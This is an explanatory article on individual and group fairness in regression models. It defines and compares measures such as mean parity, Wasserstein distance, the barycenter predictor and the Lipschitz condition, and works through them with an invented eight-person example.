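# Individual fairness and combined individual-and-group fairness in regression models

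## Regression, groups and the two ideas of fairness

Individual fairness and group fairness are two standards for judging the predictions that statistical models make about people. Group fairness requires some statistic of the predictions or errors to be equal across groups, for instance the average predicted salary of men and of women. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar predictions. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as race or gender, is called the sensitive attribute.

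Most early research on individual and group fairness dealt with yes/no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. Regression models predict numbers, such as prices, salaries, prison terms or risk scores. They raise the same concerns, but many of the tests must be reworked to apply to numbers. Individual fairness is also used less in practice than group fairness. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, attribute this to the difficulty of specifying when two people count as similar. Group statistics need only predictions, group labels and, for some, outcomes.

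### How a regression model works

A regression model starts from features, which are recorded facts about a person written as numbers x₁, x₂, …, x_d: years of schooling, say, or previous convictions. The quantity to predict is the outcome, y. From past cases that include both the features and the outcome, a training procedure finds a rule for turning features into a prediction, ŷ. In linear regression the rule is a weighted sum:

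ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Each weight w is the change in the prediction when its feature rises by one unit and the other features stay the same, and b is a constant. If schooling has a weight of 2,000 in a model of salaries in dollars, one more year of schooling adds $2,000 to the predicted salary.

Training consists of choosing the weights that make the errors on past cases small. The most common yardstick in regression, as George Washington University's *9.3 Regression Evaluation* sets out, is the mean squared error over the n people in the data:

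MSE = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Squaring each error makes an overestimate count as much as an equally large underestimate, and makes one error of 4 count as much as sixteen errors of 1.

Logistic regression handles yes-or-no outcomes, coded as 1 and 0. It computes the same kind of weighted sum, s, and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Training usually minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, give the example of a system that scores job applicants by their chance of an offer after an interview. The past outcomes are offers and rejections, but the prediction is a number, so the literature on fair regression covers logistic as well as linear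 models.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, lenders, employers and courts tend to use scores that a person then weighs, and practitioners often resist tools that make the decision for them because such tools limit their autonomy. If a cutoff were used to turn such a score into a yes or a no, the older tests would apply.

### Why tests for yes/no decisions do not carry over

Fairness tests for yes/no decisions work by counting. To check whether a bank wrongly rejects women more often than men, an auditor can take everyone who would have repaid and compare the fraction of women rejected with the fraction of men rejected. Each fraction is based on many people, because there are only two possible outcomes and two possible decisions.

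This procedure fails for numerical outcomes because the same value "may not occur even twice" in the data (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017, *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*). If only one person received a sentence of 41.5 months, for example, an auditor cannot compare the predictions for men and women who received that sentence. *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan, 2020) describes the same obstacle in terms of probability. The rates that an auditor could count become continuous densities, such as the density of overcharging a customer by a certain amount, and the analyst must either assume a shape for these densities or estimate them numerically.

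The size of an error also matters in regression. A loan decision is either right or wrong, but an insurance premium can be $5 or $500 too high. Two groups could have the same share of overcharged customers while one group pays a few dollars extra and the other pays hundreds. Counting errors is also of little use because nearly every numerical prediction is off by some amount.

One option is to compare averages, which are easy to compute, but Steinberg and colleagues warn that this can miss harmful differences, for example when one group's scores are more spread out. If everyone in one group pays $500, and half of the other group pays $200 while the other half pays $800, the averages match. A stricter test is statistical parity, which requires the same distribution of predictions in every group. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the metrics for New York's law on automated hiring tools,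 points out that this requirement is considerably stronger for numbers than for yes/no decisions, since the groups must match at every possible cutoff. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) consider it often too strict, and note that European and British pay-reporting rules require median and quartile statistics, which describe only a few points of the distribution. There is still no settled replacement for the older tests. According to *FairReweighing* (2025), the existing metrics for regression are mostly adapted from classification formulas.

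### Conditions, measures and penalties

The word "fairness" does three different jobs in this literature, and confusing them makes results hard to read.

A fairness condition is a requirement that a model either meets or fails. One example is that the average prediction must be the same for men and women. Another is the Lipschitz condition for individuals, under which the gap between two predictions is at most a constant times the distance between the two people. Models rarely achieve exact equality on real data, because two averages over different people nearly always differ slightly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a model pass if its departure from equality stays within a chosen limit.

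A measure quantifies how far a model is from meeting a condition. Steinberg and colleagues, for instance, build measures that run from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (maximally unfair). A measure can rank two models that both fail the condition, which the condition alone cannot do.

A penalty is a measure that the modeller adds to the training loss:

total loss = prediction error + λ × unfairness

The weight λ controls the trade-off between prediction error and measured unfairness. At λ = 0 this is ordinary regression, and as λ grows, training produces models with less measured unfairness but larger errors. The modeller could also leave the loss unchanged and search only among models whose unfairness stays below a limit, which makes the fairness condition a constraint in training.

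*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) turns a simple measure of group disparity into a training penalty. The measure takes the average of prediction minus outcome in a reference group and subtracts the same average for another group. If the model overestimates the reference group by 3 on average and the other group by 1, the disparity is 2. The training loss includes this disparity, with a separate weight for each group compared with the reference. However, the paper's supplement prints the term without a square or an absolute value, so it becomes negative when the model overestimates the other group more. The signed difference works well enough for an audit, but minimising it can push a model past equality and into the opposite imbalance. Squaring the difference would remove the problem.

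In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, Zhao and Ng (2026) set out a condition, a measure and a penalty for individual fairness. Their condition is the Lipschitz condition, applied only to people within a distance τ of each other. Their measure is a score for each person, equal to the absolute difference between that person's prediction and a weighted average of the predictions for nearby people, with closer people counting for more. Their penalty is λ times the average of the squared differences. They prove that if the condition holds with constant c, nobody's score exceeds c × τ.

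The reverse does not follow. Suppose a person has a prediction of 4 and two equally close neighbours with predictions of 2 and 6. The neighbours average 4, so the person's score is 0, although each neighbour's prediction is 2 away. A person with no neighbours within distance τ also scores 0, so Zhao and Ng report how many people have neighbours alongside the scores. A good value on a measure therefore does not establish that the condition nearly holds, unless someone has shown that the measure can be small only when it does.

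### One model for everyone or one per group

Berk and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling group membership in a regression model. In the single-model setting, one set of weights applies to everyone and the sensitive attribute is not a feature, though training may still use it to compute the fairness penalty. In the separate-models setting, each group has its own weights, so two people who differ only in their group can receive different predictions.

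A halfway option is to keep one linear model and add the group as a feature. This only shifts all predictions for one group up or down by a fixed amount, leaving every other weight the same for both groups. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can fail to help. Suppose a feature x takes the values 0 and 1 equally often, and the outcome equals x in one group and 1 − x in another group of the same size. The best single linear model predicts 0.5 for everyone, with a mean squared error of 0.25, even if it includes the group as a feature. Two separate models make no errors. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, the worst-case increase in loss from using one model instead of separate ones is at least 0.25. Whenever using one model does increase the loss, some group would be better served by another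 model of the same kind.

That is a worst case. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examines when separate models help for yes/no outcomes. It compares the worse-off group's loss under the best group-blind model with its loss under the best separate models. With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, using separate models never increases this loss. Separate models help most when the groups have similar features but those features relate to the outcome differently in each group. They help little when the features relate to the outcome in much the same way in both groups, or when the groups' features differ so much that one flexible model can already treat the groups differently.

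When data are limited, a separate model may be worse for the smaller group because it overfits the small sample. This seems to have happened when Berk and colleagues trained single and separate models on six datasets. On almost all of them, separate models barely improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and sometimes made it worse. One dataset covers crime in 1,994 American communities, with 128 features each, but the smaller group has only 227 communities. A separate linear model for that group must fit well over a hundred weights to about two hundred cases. Berk and colleagues conclude that the dispute over whether models may use race and gender could matter less than people expect, at least for linear and logistic regression on data like theirs. I would not extend that conclusion to groups with ample data, where overfitting is less of a concern.

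Modellers often don't get to make this choice. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions forbid different weights for different demographic groups in tasks such as hiring. Such differences are more widely permitted in medicine, but practice varies with the attribute. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 highly cited papers on predicting heart disease and found that six built separate models by sex and none did so by race or ethnicity.

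For years, doctors compared a patient's breathing test with a race-specific prediction of normal lung function. The prediction was lower for Black patients, so a weak result could pass as normal. In 2023 the European and American professional societies endorsed a single equation that doesn't use race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) collects estimates of the effects. Eligibility for disability compensation would double among Black adults and fall by a quarter among White adults. But more Black applicants would fail the lung tests for jobs such as firefighting, and in a study with hypothetical cases, surgeons' referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery fell from 79% to 53%. The same change in a prediction helps patients when a low reading qualifies them for treatment or money, and harms them when it excludes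 them from a job or an operation.

### Eight people and two models

This invented example is small enough to calculate each definition of fairness by hand. Groups A and B have four people each. In each group, two people have a true outcome of 3 and two have a true outcome of 5. People with the same outcome also have the same qualification profile, so the distance between them is 0. The distance between the two profiles is 2. Models P and Q both use some features outside the profile, so they can give different predictions to two people with the same profile.

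| Person | Group | Profile | True outcome | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | low | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A2 | A | low | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A3 | A | high | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| A4 | A | high | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| B1 | B | low | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B2 | B | low | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B3 | B | high | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B4 | B | high | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Model P is off by 1 for all eight people, so its mean squared error is 1. Model Q is off by 1 for the four people in group A and correct for the four in group B, so its mean squared error is 0.5. Model Q is therefore more accurate, but it is less clear which model is fairer.

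## Group fairness when predictions are numbers

Models P and Q score the same on two common measures of group fairness. Under both models, groups A and B have the same average prediction, and their distributions of predictions differ by the same amount. The models score differently on other group measures, but P is fairer by some of them and Q by others.

### Equal averages

Mean parity requires the average prediction to be the same in every group. The usual measure is the mean gap, the difference between two groups' averages. Model P predicts 2, 4, 6 and 6 for group A and 4, 4, 4 and 6 for group B, so both groups average 4.5. Under model Q, both groups average 4. The mean gap is therefore 0 for both models.

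*Intersectional Divergence* (Germino, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) credits this measure to Calders and colleagues (2013), who worked on linear regression. Agarwal and colleagues classify the 2013 approach as a limited form of independence between predictions and the sensitive attribute. It constrains only a few summary numbers, such as an average or a correlation, and not the rest of the distribution.

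Mean parity requires only that groups have the same average prediction, which can be an advantage. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) gives the example of a lender who wants comparable average credit scores across demographic groups but doesn't need the scores to have the same spread. The paper also uses a measure, DPVar, that works for attributes with many values, such as age. DPVar is the variance of the average prediction across values of the attribute, and it is 0 exactly when mean parity holds. If two groups of equal size average 4 and 6, each is 1 away from the overall average of 5, so DPVar is 1.

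### Equal distributions

Agarwal and colleagues write statistical parity as a condition on every possible cutoff z:

P(ŷ ≥ z | group a) = P(ŷ ≥ z), for every group a and every z

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance measures how far a model's predictions depart from this condition. It is the largest difference, over all numbers t, between the shares of the two groups with predictions at or below t. Under model P, half of group A and three quarters of group B have predictions at or below 4. The difference of 0.25 is the largest for any t, so it is the distance. Under model Q, a quarter of group A and half of group B have predictions at or below 3, and the distance is again 0.25.

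Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the whole population instead of with the other group. For two groups of equal size, this halves the distance, to 0.125 here, so readers need to know which version a reported limit refers to in order to interpret it.

A small Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance also doesn't guarantee compliance with the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, which requires the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The distance limits the difference between selection rates, not their ratio, so with a distance of 0.05, a high cutoff could still select 10% of one group and 5% of another.

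Another weakness is that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance ignores how far apart the predictions are. If everyone in one group gets 100 and everyone in the other gets 101, the distance is 1, the maximum. It is still 1 if the second group gets 1,000. The Wasserstein distance depends on the size of the gap. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) defines its square as the smallest average squared distance over all ways of matching one distribution to the other. For two groups of equal size, the average is smallest when predictions are paired by rank, from lowest to highest. Under model P the differences within the pairs are −2, 0, 2 and 0. Their squares average 2, so the distance is √2, or about 1.41. Under model Q the differences are −1, 1, −1 and 1, and the distance is 1. By this measure model Q is closer to statistical parity.

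### Equal predictions for equal outcomes

Statistical parity does not use true outcomes, so a model that predicts everyone perfectly fails the test if one group has higher outcomes. Outcome-conditional parity avoids this problem by requiring predictions to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same true outcome. It is the regression counterpart of equalized odds, a test for yes/no decisions that compares error rates across groups.

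Among people with a true outcome of 3, model P predicts an average of 3 for group A and 4 for group B. Among people with an outcome of 5, it predicts an average of 6 for group A and 5 for group B. These gaps are equal and opposite, and they cancel in the overall average. Model Q has no mean gap at either outcome, but it still fails the full condition because its predictions are more spread out for group A. For both models, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two groups' predictions is 0.5 at each outcome.

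Because exact outcomes rarely repeat in real data, analysts must either group nearby outcomes or give more weight to pairs of people with closer outcomes, as the group penalty of Berk and colleagues does. The condition also doesn't test whether the recorded outcomes are themselves fair. Chzhen and colleagues, using salaries as their example, point out that current market salaries may be discriminatory. If employers underpay women, a model that exactly reproduces the underpayment still satisfies outcome-conditional parity.

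### Equal errors, or a ceiling on errors

Another approach compares prediction errors across groups. An equal-error rule requires the average error to be the same in every group, and the gap between groups measures how far a model departs from the rule. Model P has a mean squared error of 1 in both groups, so its gap is 0. Model Q has an error of 1 for group A and 0 for group B, so its gap is 1. Model P therefore does better under this rule, even though model Q has no larger error for anyone and makes perfect predictions for group B.

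Agarwal and colleagues avoid this result with bounded group loss, which only sets a ceiling ζ on the average loss in each group:

E[loss | group a] ≤ ζ, for every group a

Under this rule, a model never has to get worse for one group to match another. Both example models pass with a ceiling of 1 but fail with a ceiling of 0.5 because of group A. If no model can bring a group below the ceiling, Agarwal and colleagues recommend collecting more data on that group or finding features more informative about its members. Training under a ceiling is fairly simple because it reduces to ordinary training with different weights on different groups. Germino and colleagues use the name "bounded group loss" for the difference in error between groups, so results under that name are not always comparable.

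| Measure | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.41 | 1 |
| Mean gap at outcome 3 (A minus B) | −1 | 0 |
| Mean gap at outcome 5 (A minus B) | +1 | 0 |
| Mean squared error in A and in B | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

### The most accurate predictor under statistical parity

Chzhen and colleagues worked out which predictor has the lowest mean squared error among all those that satisfy statistical parity exactly. It starts from the best unrestricted predictor, f*, which may use a person's group, and adjusts each prediction in three steps:

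1. Find the person's rank within their own group, meaning the share of the group with predictions at or below theirs.
2. Look up the prediction at that rank in every group.
3. Average these predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population.

In symbols, the fair prediction for a person with features x in group s is

g*(x, s) = Σ p_r × Q_r(F_s(f*(x, s))), summed over all groups r

Here F_s turns a prediction into a rank within group s, Q_r turns a rank into a prediction in group r, and p_r is group r's share of the population.

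Suppose a quarter of job candidates belong to a minority group. One minority candidate has a predicted market salary of $48,000, which is the 70th percentile for that group. The 70th percentile for the majority is $60,000. The fair prediction is 0.25 × $48,000 + 0.75 × $60,000 = $57,000, and a majority candidate at the 70th percentile gets the same. The minority candidate gains $9,000 and the majority candidate loses $3,000. Since there are three majority candidates for every minority candidate, the total salary bill doesn't change.

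The proof relies on two facts. First, no predictor can remove the noise part of the error, so the most accurate fair predictor is the one whose predictions are closest to those of f* in average squared distance. Second, keeping a set of numbers in order gives them a new distribution with the smallest average squared change. The best common distribution is then the Wasserstein barycenter, which has the smallest average squared transport distance to the groups' distributions.

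The same steps applied to model P give these results:

| Rank within group | Group A | Group B | New prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Highest | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The distributions now match exactly. But B1, B2 and B3 all had a prediction of 4, and now one gets 3, one gets 4 and one gets 5. The theorem assumes no ties. In practice, the method breaks ties by adding a tiny random number to each prediction, so chance decides which of the three gets 3 and which gets 5. This is one way the barycenter predictor can conflict with individual fairness.

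The method needs true outcomes only to train the original model. The adjustment uses predictions and group labels, so an organisation can add it to a model it already has. Chzhen and colleagues prove that, however accurate the original model is, the expected Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the size of the smaller group's sample. The limit is 0.06 for a sample of 10,000, but 0.40 for a sample of 227, the size of the smaller group in Berk and colleagues' crime data. These are worst-case limits, so the actual distance may be much smaller. In practice, the method also needs to know each person's group when it makes a prediction, which the law may not allow.

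### Looser versions of parity

Enforcing full parity can change predictions across the whole distribution, even when only one part of it is a concern. Several papers from 2026 therefore propose criteria weaker than full parity.

Charpentier and colleagues require the groups' score distributions to match only at a few chosen points. For example, a rule might require a quarter of each group to score below 500 and half below 600. In a weaker version, the share below each threshold must be equal across groups but can take any value. Lending audits in the United States similarly compare groups' approval rates at the cutoffs lenders use.

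The most accurate predictor of this kind assigns each group a fixed penalty or reward at each threshold, which applies to predictions at or below that threshold. Each person's new prediction minimises the squared change from the original plus any penalties, with rewards counted as negative penalties. A prediction far from every threshold stays roughly the same, because crossing one would increase the squared change by more than it would reduce the penalties. A prediction close to a threshold may move to the other side. Charpentier and colleagues warn that this can disturb rankings near a cutoff, and that badly chosen thresholds can hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution. The second problem seems serious if the organisation under scrutiny picks the thresholds.

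*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) requires parity only above a threshold. For example, a hospital might give intensive monitoring to patients whose predicted risk exceeds the threshold, and want the groups' predictions to match only in that range. The method fixes the share p of each group that must fall at or below the threshold. People ranked above p in their group get the barycenter prediction, raised to just above the threshold if necessary. Everyone else keeps their original prediction, capped at the threshold. The method can also choose the p that gives the smallest error.

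Le Nhat and colleagues tested this on data about crime, law students and California house prices. Lowering the threshold brought the groups' overall distributions closer together but increased the error. In a simulation, the adjustment left a gap below the threshold in one group's predictions and a cluster just above it in the other's. Two people with nearly equal original predictions can therefore end up on opposite sides of the gap.

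Petrulionyte and colleagues go back to mean parity and use DPVar itself as the fairness penalty. The average prediction for each value of the sensitive attribute changes whenever the model changes, so they train a second model to predict the first model's output from that attribute. The penalty then pushes predictions down for people whose demographic profile has above-average predictions, and up for people whose profile has below-average ones.

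They tested two versions of the method on the data about crime in American communities. The sensitive attribute was a profile of ten numbers covering race, age, foreign birth and English proficiency. They compared the versions with an older penalty on average predictions, using for each method the settings that minimised error plus twice DPVar on validation data. One version reduced mean squared error by 0.0202 and DPVar by 0.0616 relative to the older penalty, and did better on the combined objective in all five splits of the data. The outcome has a variance of about 1, so the reduction in error is roughly 2% of that variance.

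This comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is. The older penalty would have needed about 3.6 trillion evaluation points to handle ten attributes, so Petrulionyte and colleagues applied it to a profile compressed to two numbers. When DPVar was weighted ten times as heavily as error, the same version won in four of the five splits, by a much smaller margin, and the other version lost in all five.

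Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, keep full parity but extend the barycenter result to other losses. They prove, under fairly general conditions, that the best fair predictor turns each person's prediction into a rank within their group and gives everyone at that rank the same value. Only the value depends on the loss. For squared error it is the weighted average that Chzhen and colleagues found, and for absolute error it is a median, which usually has no formula.

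The choice of loss can affect whose predictions change more. In the salary example, suppose actual salaries vary little around their predictions. Under absolute error, the common value at the 70th percentile would then be close to the majority's $60,000. The minority candidate's prediction would rise by almost $12,000, while the majority candidate's would hardly change.

When there is no formula, Feng and colleagues train one model per group, convert its predictions to ranks, and fit one increasing curve from rank to outcome using data from all groups. Across 100 random splits of the crime data, this method predicted chosen quantiles of the crime rate more accurately than an earlier fair method and kept the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance low.

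### Combinations of attributes

A model can look fair by race and by sex and still treat women of one race differently from everyone else. Germino and colleagues trained models on three datasets and compared the average absolute error by race, for everyone and then for men and women separately. In American survey data on income, the error was 26.8% higher for people who were neither Black nor Hispanic than for Black and Hispanic people. Among men it was 48.6% higher, and among women 3.3% lower. In COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants, the overall gap by race was only 1.0%, but among women the error was 13.9% higher for white defendants.

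The income test set has fewer than 500 people in four subgroups, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Absolute errors also tend to grow with income, so the large gap among men may partly reflect higher pay.

Intersectional Divergence, or ID, extends the gap in group error to every combination of attributes. It also gives more weight to errors on outcomes that matter more. A relevance function assigns each true outcome a number from 0 to 1. Experts can choose this function, and otherwise extreme outcomes get high values and the median gets the lowest. For each relevance level t, the calculation includes only people whose outcomes have relevance t or higher. It finds the mean squared error of each subgroup a among these people, MSE_a(t), and subtracts the lowest from the highest. ID averages this difference over all levels:

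ID = ∫₀¹ [max MSE_a(t) − min MSE_a(t)] dt

If every outcome in the eight-person example has relevance 1, ID equals the gap in group error, which is 0 for model P and 1 for model Q.

A model could reduce ID by making worse predictions for the best-served subgroup. Germino and colleagues therefore train with a different loss, the sum of the errors of all subgroups except the best-served one. They ranked 13 methods over 80 trials. A method that gave equal weight to this loss and to accuracy on relevant outcomes had an average rank of 3.3 on ID, compared with 4.6 for ordinary boosted decision trees. On mean squared error, its average rank was 6.8, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary trees.

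Each additional yes/no attribute doubles the number of subgroups. Ten such attributes give 1,024 subgroups, and in most datasets many of them would have few or no members.

### Differences inside a group

Petrulionyte and colleagues caution that a low DPVar does not guarantee individual fairness. The same is true of every other measure in this section, including those for small subgroups. Suppose a model gave both groups the predictions that model Q gives group A, which are 2, 4, 4 and 6. The groups would then have the same average, distribution, predictions at each true outcome and error, so every gap would be 0. But A1 and A2 have the same qualification profile and true outcome, and the model would predict 2 for one and 4 for the other, as it would for B1 and B2. If the predictions set salaries, one person in each pair would earn half as much as an equally qualified colleague.

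## Individual fairness: similar people, similar predictions

A test has to compare people instead of groups to catch the gap between A1 and A2. It needs a similarity metric, which assigns a distance to each pair of people for the task at hand, and a limit on how much two predictions may differ at a given distance. The definitions work with any metric, and how to obtain one is a separate and harder question.

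### The Lipschitz condition

The standard definition comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They had decisions in mind, such as which credit card to advertise to a visitor to a website. Their classifier is randomized: it gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible decisions, and then draws one. The condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y

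Here d is the distance between the people and D is a distance between the distributions. One option for D is the total variation distance, which for a yes/no decision is the difference between the two probabilities of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, the classifier may approve them with probabilities 0.60 and 0.68, but not 0.60 and 0.75.

Decisions are random so that the chance of a yes can rise gradually. A fixed cutoff breaks the condition for two nearly identical people on either side of it, because a certain yes and a certain no have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum.

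Dwork and colleagues also consider a distance equal to the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's probabilities of any decision. This distance is much stricter than total variation about rare outcomes. Chances of 1% and 5% differ by only 0.04 in total variation, but their ratio is 5, and its logarithm is about 1.6.

Regression doesn't need randomness, because numbers can already change gradually. Total variation would be useless here, since two different fixed predictions are 1 apart whether they differ by $1 or $1,000. The numerical version uses the absolute difference instead:

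|ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ| ≤ K × d(i, j), for every pair of people i and j

The constant K converts distance into units of the prediction. If the distance is the difference in years of experience and K is $2,000 per year, the predicted salaries of two people half a year apart may differ by at most $1,000. Someone has to set K in advance, because in any finite dataset where no two people are at distance zero, the model will pass if K is large enough.

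When two different people are at distance zero, the condition requires identical predictions, whatever K is. Models P and Q both fail because A1 and A2 have the same profile but get predictions of 2 and 4. A model that predicts 3 for every low profile and 5 for every high one passes with K = 1, because the profiles are 2 apart.

### The (ε, δ) condition

A second definition replaces the constant with two thresholds, ε and δ. If two people are closer than ε, their predictions must differ by less than δ. John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020) state this definition for both classification and regression in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*. Papers differ on whether a gap of exactly δ is allowed, and some swap ε and δ.

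This condition allows two people at distance zero to receive different predictions, as long as the gap is below δ. With ε = 1, models P and Q both pass at δ = 3 and fail at δ = 2, because the largest gap between predictions for people with the same profile is 2 in each model.

A model that meets the Lipschitz condition with constant K also meets the threshold condition with δ = Kε, as Xu and Strohmer (2024) note in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*. The reverse does not hold, although Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe the two conditions as equivalent. A model can meet the threshold condition but violate the Lipschitz condition at distance zero or at a cutoff. Suppose an insurer charges everyone the same premium, plus $90 for risk scores of 70 or more. With ε = 5 points and δ = $100, the insurer meets the threshold condition. The matching Lipschitz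 constant is $20 per point, so premiums for scores of 69.9 and 70.1 may differ by at most $4, but they differ by $90.

For distant pairs the threshold condition is the looser one again, because it sets no direct limit on people further apart than ε.

The Lipschitz and (ε, δ) conditions treat people at distance zero differently, which matters most when a model uses group membership. Xu and Strohmer allow models to use it but measure distance by qualifications alone. Equally qualified people from different groups are then at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition requires exactly the same prediction for them, which rules out most adjustments by group. The (ε, δ) condition allows a group adjustment smaller than δ.

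*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) offers a compromise in which the gap between two people's predictions may be at most the distance between them plus a small constant τ. Predictions for equally qualified people can therefore differ by up to τ, and the limit still grows with distance.

### What weight shrinkage already does

A linear model meets the Lipschitz condition automatically if distance means ordinary Euclidean distance between feature vectors. When one prediction is subtracted from another, the constant b cancels, which leaves

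|ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ| = |w · (xᵢ − xⱼ)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). So K equals ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weights of 3 and 4 give K = 5. Two people who differ by 0.6 on the first feature and 0.8 on the second are 1 apart, and their predictions differ by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so no smaller constant would cover every possible pair. For logistic regression the constant is ‖w‖/4, because the curve that turns sums into probabilities never has a slope above 1/4.

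Ridge regression, a common way to reduce overfitting, adds λ‖w‖² to the training loss. This shrinks the weights and therefore lowers K, so a modeller who uses it may gain some individual fairness without intending to.

How much shrinkage in ridge regression improves individual fairness depends on the metric used to compare people. Euclidean distance, for example, changes if you record experience in months instead of years. If the metric leaves out a feature that the model uses, such as postcode, two people can have a distance of zero but receive different predictions. The model then meets the individual fairness condition only if its weight on postcode is exactly zero, which ridge regression rarely produces. Shrinkage also pulls everyone's predictions together, including those of very different people.

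John and colleagues count two people as similar if they differ on each feature by no more than that feature's threshold. For a linear model on continuous features, the largest possible gap between similar people's predictions is the sum of each threshold times the size of the feature's weight. A threshold wider than the feature's range counts only as the range. Suppose a salary model adds $2,000 per year of schooling and $500 per year of experience. If people count as similar when they are within one year on schooling and two on experience, their predicted salaries can differ by up to $3,000.

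### Worst pair, average pair or share of pairs

To measure how far a model is from meeting either condition, an analyst must summarise the gaps between similar people's predictions. There are several ways to do this.

Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, measure the largest gap between the predictions for any two possible people within distance ε, including people who appear in no dataset. If this gap is no larger than δ, the model meets the (ε, δ) condition for everyone. The exact gap is hard to compute for a neural network, so they calculate an upper bound by enclosing each curved part of the network between straight lines. A bound below δ proves that the network meets the condition, but a network with a bound above δ may also meet it.

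Sampling people and looking for bad pairs is much less reliable. John and colleagues tried both approaches on a linear model of credit decisions. Their solver found two possible applicants who got different decisions although they differed only in the recorded category for sex and marital status. A random search with 50,000 samples found no such pair.

The worst case can also serve as a training penalty. For each person in the training data, Benussi and colleagues find the possible neighbour with the most different prediction and add that gap to the loss. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) reports that training a network of only 32 hidden units to satisfy the condition everywhere can take up to 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors. That paper instead uses a local version, which gives each person the largest gap between their prediction and that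 of any possible neighbour.

A more forgiving measure is the share of pairs that break the limit. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, study models that predict probabilities, and call a model approximately fair if

P(|ŷ(x) − ŷ(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ) ≤ α

for two people x and x′ drawn at random. At most a share α of pairs may exceed the distance by more than γ.

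Rothblum and Yona weaken the condition because perfect fairness on a sample does little to ensure fairness in the population, since the next person to apply may be very similar to someone in the sample and get a very different prediction. If a model meets the weaker condition on a large enough sample, then with high probability it meets nearly the same limits in the population. Halving the margin on either α or γ quadruples the sample size that the theorem requires. They also describe a task that has a perfectly fair and perfectly accurate linear model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm required to be perfectly fair can do much better than guessing on this task, but an efficient algorithm exists for the approximate version.

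The weaker condition does not protect single individuals, as they acknowledge. A group of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs. With α at 1%, a model could treat five people unfairly compared with everyone else and still pass, because those five appear in only 4,985 pairs. If only 1% of all pairs are similar, the model could also break the limit for every one of them and still pass.

The average gap over neighbouring pairs avoids this second problem because it excludes distant pairs. Zhao and Ng use it to check their own score.

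In the eight-person example there are 12 pairs with the same profile, six for each profile. The measures over these pairs are:

| Measure over same-profile pairs | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 2 | 2 |
| Average gap | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared gap | 2 | 1.33 |
| Share of pairs with any gap | 50% | 83% |
| Share of pairs with a gap above 1 | 50% | 17% |

The models tie on the largest and average gaps. Model P does better if any gap counts as a violation, and model Q does better if only gaps above 1 count.

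### The local-consistency score

A list of bad pairs doesn't tell an auditor whose case to review, because either member of a pair could be the one with the odd prediction. The score of Zhao and Ng, introduced earlier, belongs to a single person. In symbols, it is the size of the residual

rᵢ = ŷᵢ − Σ Pᵢⱼ ŷⱼ, summed over all people j

The sum is a weighted average over person i's neighbours. Each person j within distance τ of person i starts with a weight of exp(−γ × d(i, j)²), which is 1 at distance zero and falls with distance at a rate set by γ. Everyone further away gets a weight of 0. Each weight is then divided by the total to give Pᵢⱼ, so the final weights add up to 1. Person i counts as a neighbour too, so the total is never zero and the average always exists.

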